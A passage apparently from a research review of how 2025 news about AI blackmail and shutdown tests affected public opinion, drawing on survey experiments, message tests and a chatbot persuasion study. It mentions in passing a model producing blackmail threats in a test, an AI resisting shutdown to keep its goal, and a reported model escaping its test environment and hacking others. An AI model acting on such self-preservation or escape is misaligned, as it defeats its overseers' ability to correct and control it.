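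After reading about AI risk, people viewed AI's impact on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, and for safety testing the data were about 37 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it had not. The result was inconclusive for opinions on loss of control, the subject closest to the shutdown tests.

The researchers compared the Doomsday group's answers only with its own earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, the second survey used different questions from the first, and this difference could explain part of any change. Another 718 people took the same surveys after reading neutral explanations of AI. Comparing the two groups' changes would be a better test.

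In the paper's main experiment, some of the 718 participants read text that described AI in human terms, with words like "think" and "behave", and others read a version without such words. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. The content of the 2025 headlines therefore probably mattered more than whether they made Claude sound like a person.

Two other tests found even less effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading material about AI safety, but the data were too weak to establish an effect. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an experiment that the website Clearer Thinking ran with 403 Americans in October 2025. About half read one-sentence definitions of 16 AI worries, and the rest also read longer descriptions with examples. The description of superintelligence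 explained why an AI with a goal would try to stop anyone from switching it off, which is the idea behind the shutdown tests. Across all 16 worries, average concern was 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People report much bigger changes when researchers ask them directly whether a text affected them. In a pilot by Wilson, who was arguing for a mass movement on AI safety, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Readers may say this out of politeness, or because they feel more concerned while the topic is fresh in their minds. These self-reports are not comparable with differences between randomly assigned groups.

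### Message tests by advocacy and research groups

Campaigners have tested many messages about AI, but mostly to find out which ones people prefer. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks. Respondents saw four messages at a time from a set of 18 and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

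This method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if every message works. The low score for existential risk is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about it change beliefs. A person can come to think that AI could end humanity and still be more willing to sign a petition about their children's safety.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies think tank, tested anonymous quotations on almost 6,200 Americans. Sixty percent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that developers must build moral judgement into their work, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. None of the reported quotations were about blackmail or shutdown, and agreement with a quotation does not show whether it changed anyone's mind.

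The message most similar to the self-preservation reports was about a different incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to react to a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

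Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures, sample size or funder. The August script also differed in other ways, for example by including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Still, it seems plausible that a real event persuades people who dismiss warnings as speculation. The blackmail test was only partly a real event, because the model produced the threats but the company, the engineer and the affair were invented. A sceptical reader could easily dismiss that story too.

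### Forced and chosen exposure

Participants in an experiment have to read what the researchers give them, whereas people who see a headline on their phone can scroll past it. Hou and colleagues also tested participants' comprehension and excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine.

A recent field experiment measured how much this matters for chatbots, though not for news. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot to use in daily life. Coefficient Giving, which also funds a lot of AI safety work, funded the study. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which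 a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Eight weeks of occasional persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the occasional persuasion by 1.

Lack of exposure only partly explained the small effect. Forty percent of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic conversations. But the estimated effect on people who did encounter it was only 0.068 standard deviations. The relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. A passing mention seems to be much less persuasive than a discussion a person has agreed to.

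A story about AI blackmail is more memorable than an aside about basic income, so the gap could be smaller for the 2025 reports. But many people who "heard the story" probably saw one headline, while Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines in a row, each with the article's opening lines.

Those participants also read no opposing messages. In late May 2025, people could see the blackmail story next to an advertisement for a helpful new AI product or an article calling the test contrived. But competing messages do not always offset an alarming one. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

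Earlier exposure to a message makes an experiment understate its effect. Suppose the blackmail story raises concern by 10 points, but 40% of participants heard it months ago and are still affected. If showing it to them again changes nothing, the experiment finds a rise of only 6 points. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could not have heard the blackmail story, but extinction warnings had been in the news since 2023. Travis M. suggests that people in the Clearer Thinking study may already have had settled opinions, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

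An experiment on the story itself would still be worth running. Researchers could give one group only the BBC's headline, another the full article, including the forced choice between blackmail and replacement, and a third an unrelated article. About 400 people per group would give a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect. They should ask participants at the end whether they already knew the story, and question everyone again a month later.

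### How fast the effect fades

Most of these studies measured opinion within minutes or hours of exposure, while the polls of June 2025 came weeks after the first headlines. Velez and colleagues have some evidence on how long such effects last. In a side test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise made opinions more positive by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. Both estimates are uncertain, so the apparent fading could be partly chance.

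Similarly, in the main experiment, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the basic income argument within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. Velez and colleagues warn against treating these figures as causal, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others.

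If the effect of the blackmail story faded at the same rate as in the social media test, then

share of the effect left after t weeks = 0.60^(t/3)

About 60% of the effect of the first headlines would have remained during Pew's interviews in mid-June 2025, 40% during YouGov's in late June, and 15% during YouGov's in August. These estimates are rough because effects often fade quickly at first and then level off, and because *Agentic Misalignment* revived the story on 20 June.

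If one in five adults heard the story in May and reacted as strongly as Hoes and Gilardi's participants, by about 10 points, the initial national rise would have been 2 points. It would have shrunk to 1.2 points by the time of Pew's poll and 0.8 points by YouGov's late June poll. Even the initial rise would have been too small for either poll to detect.
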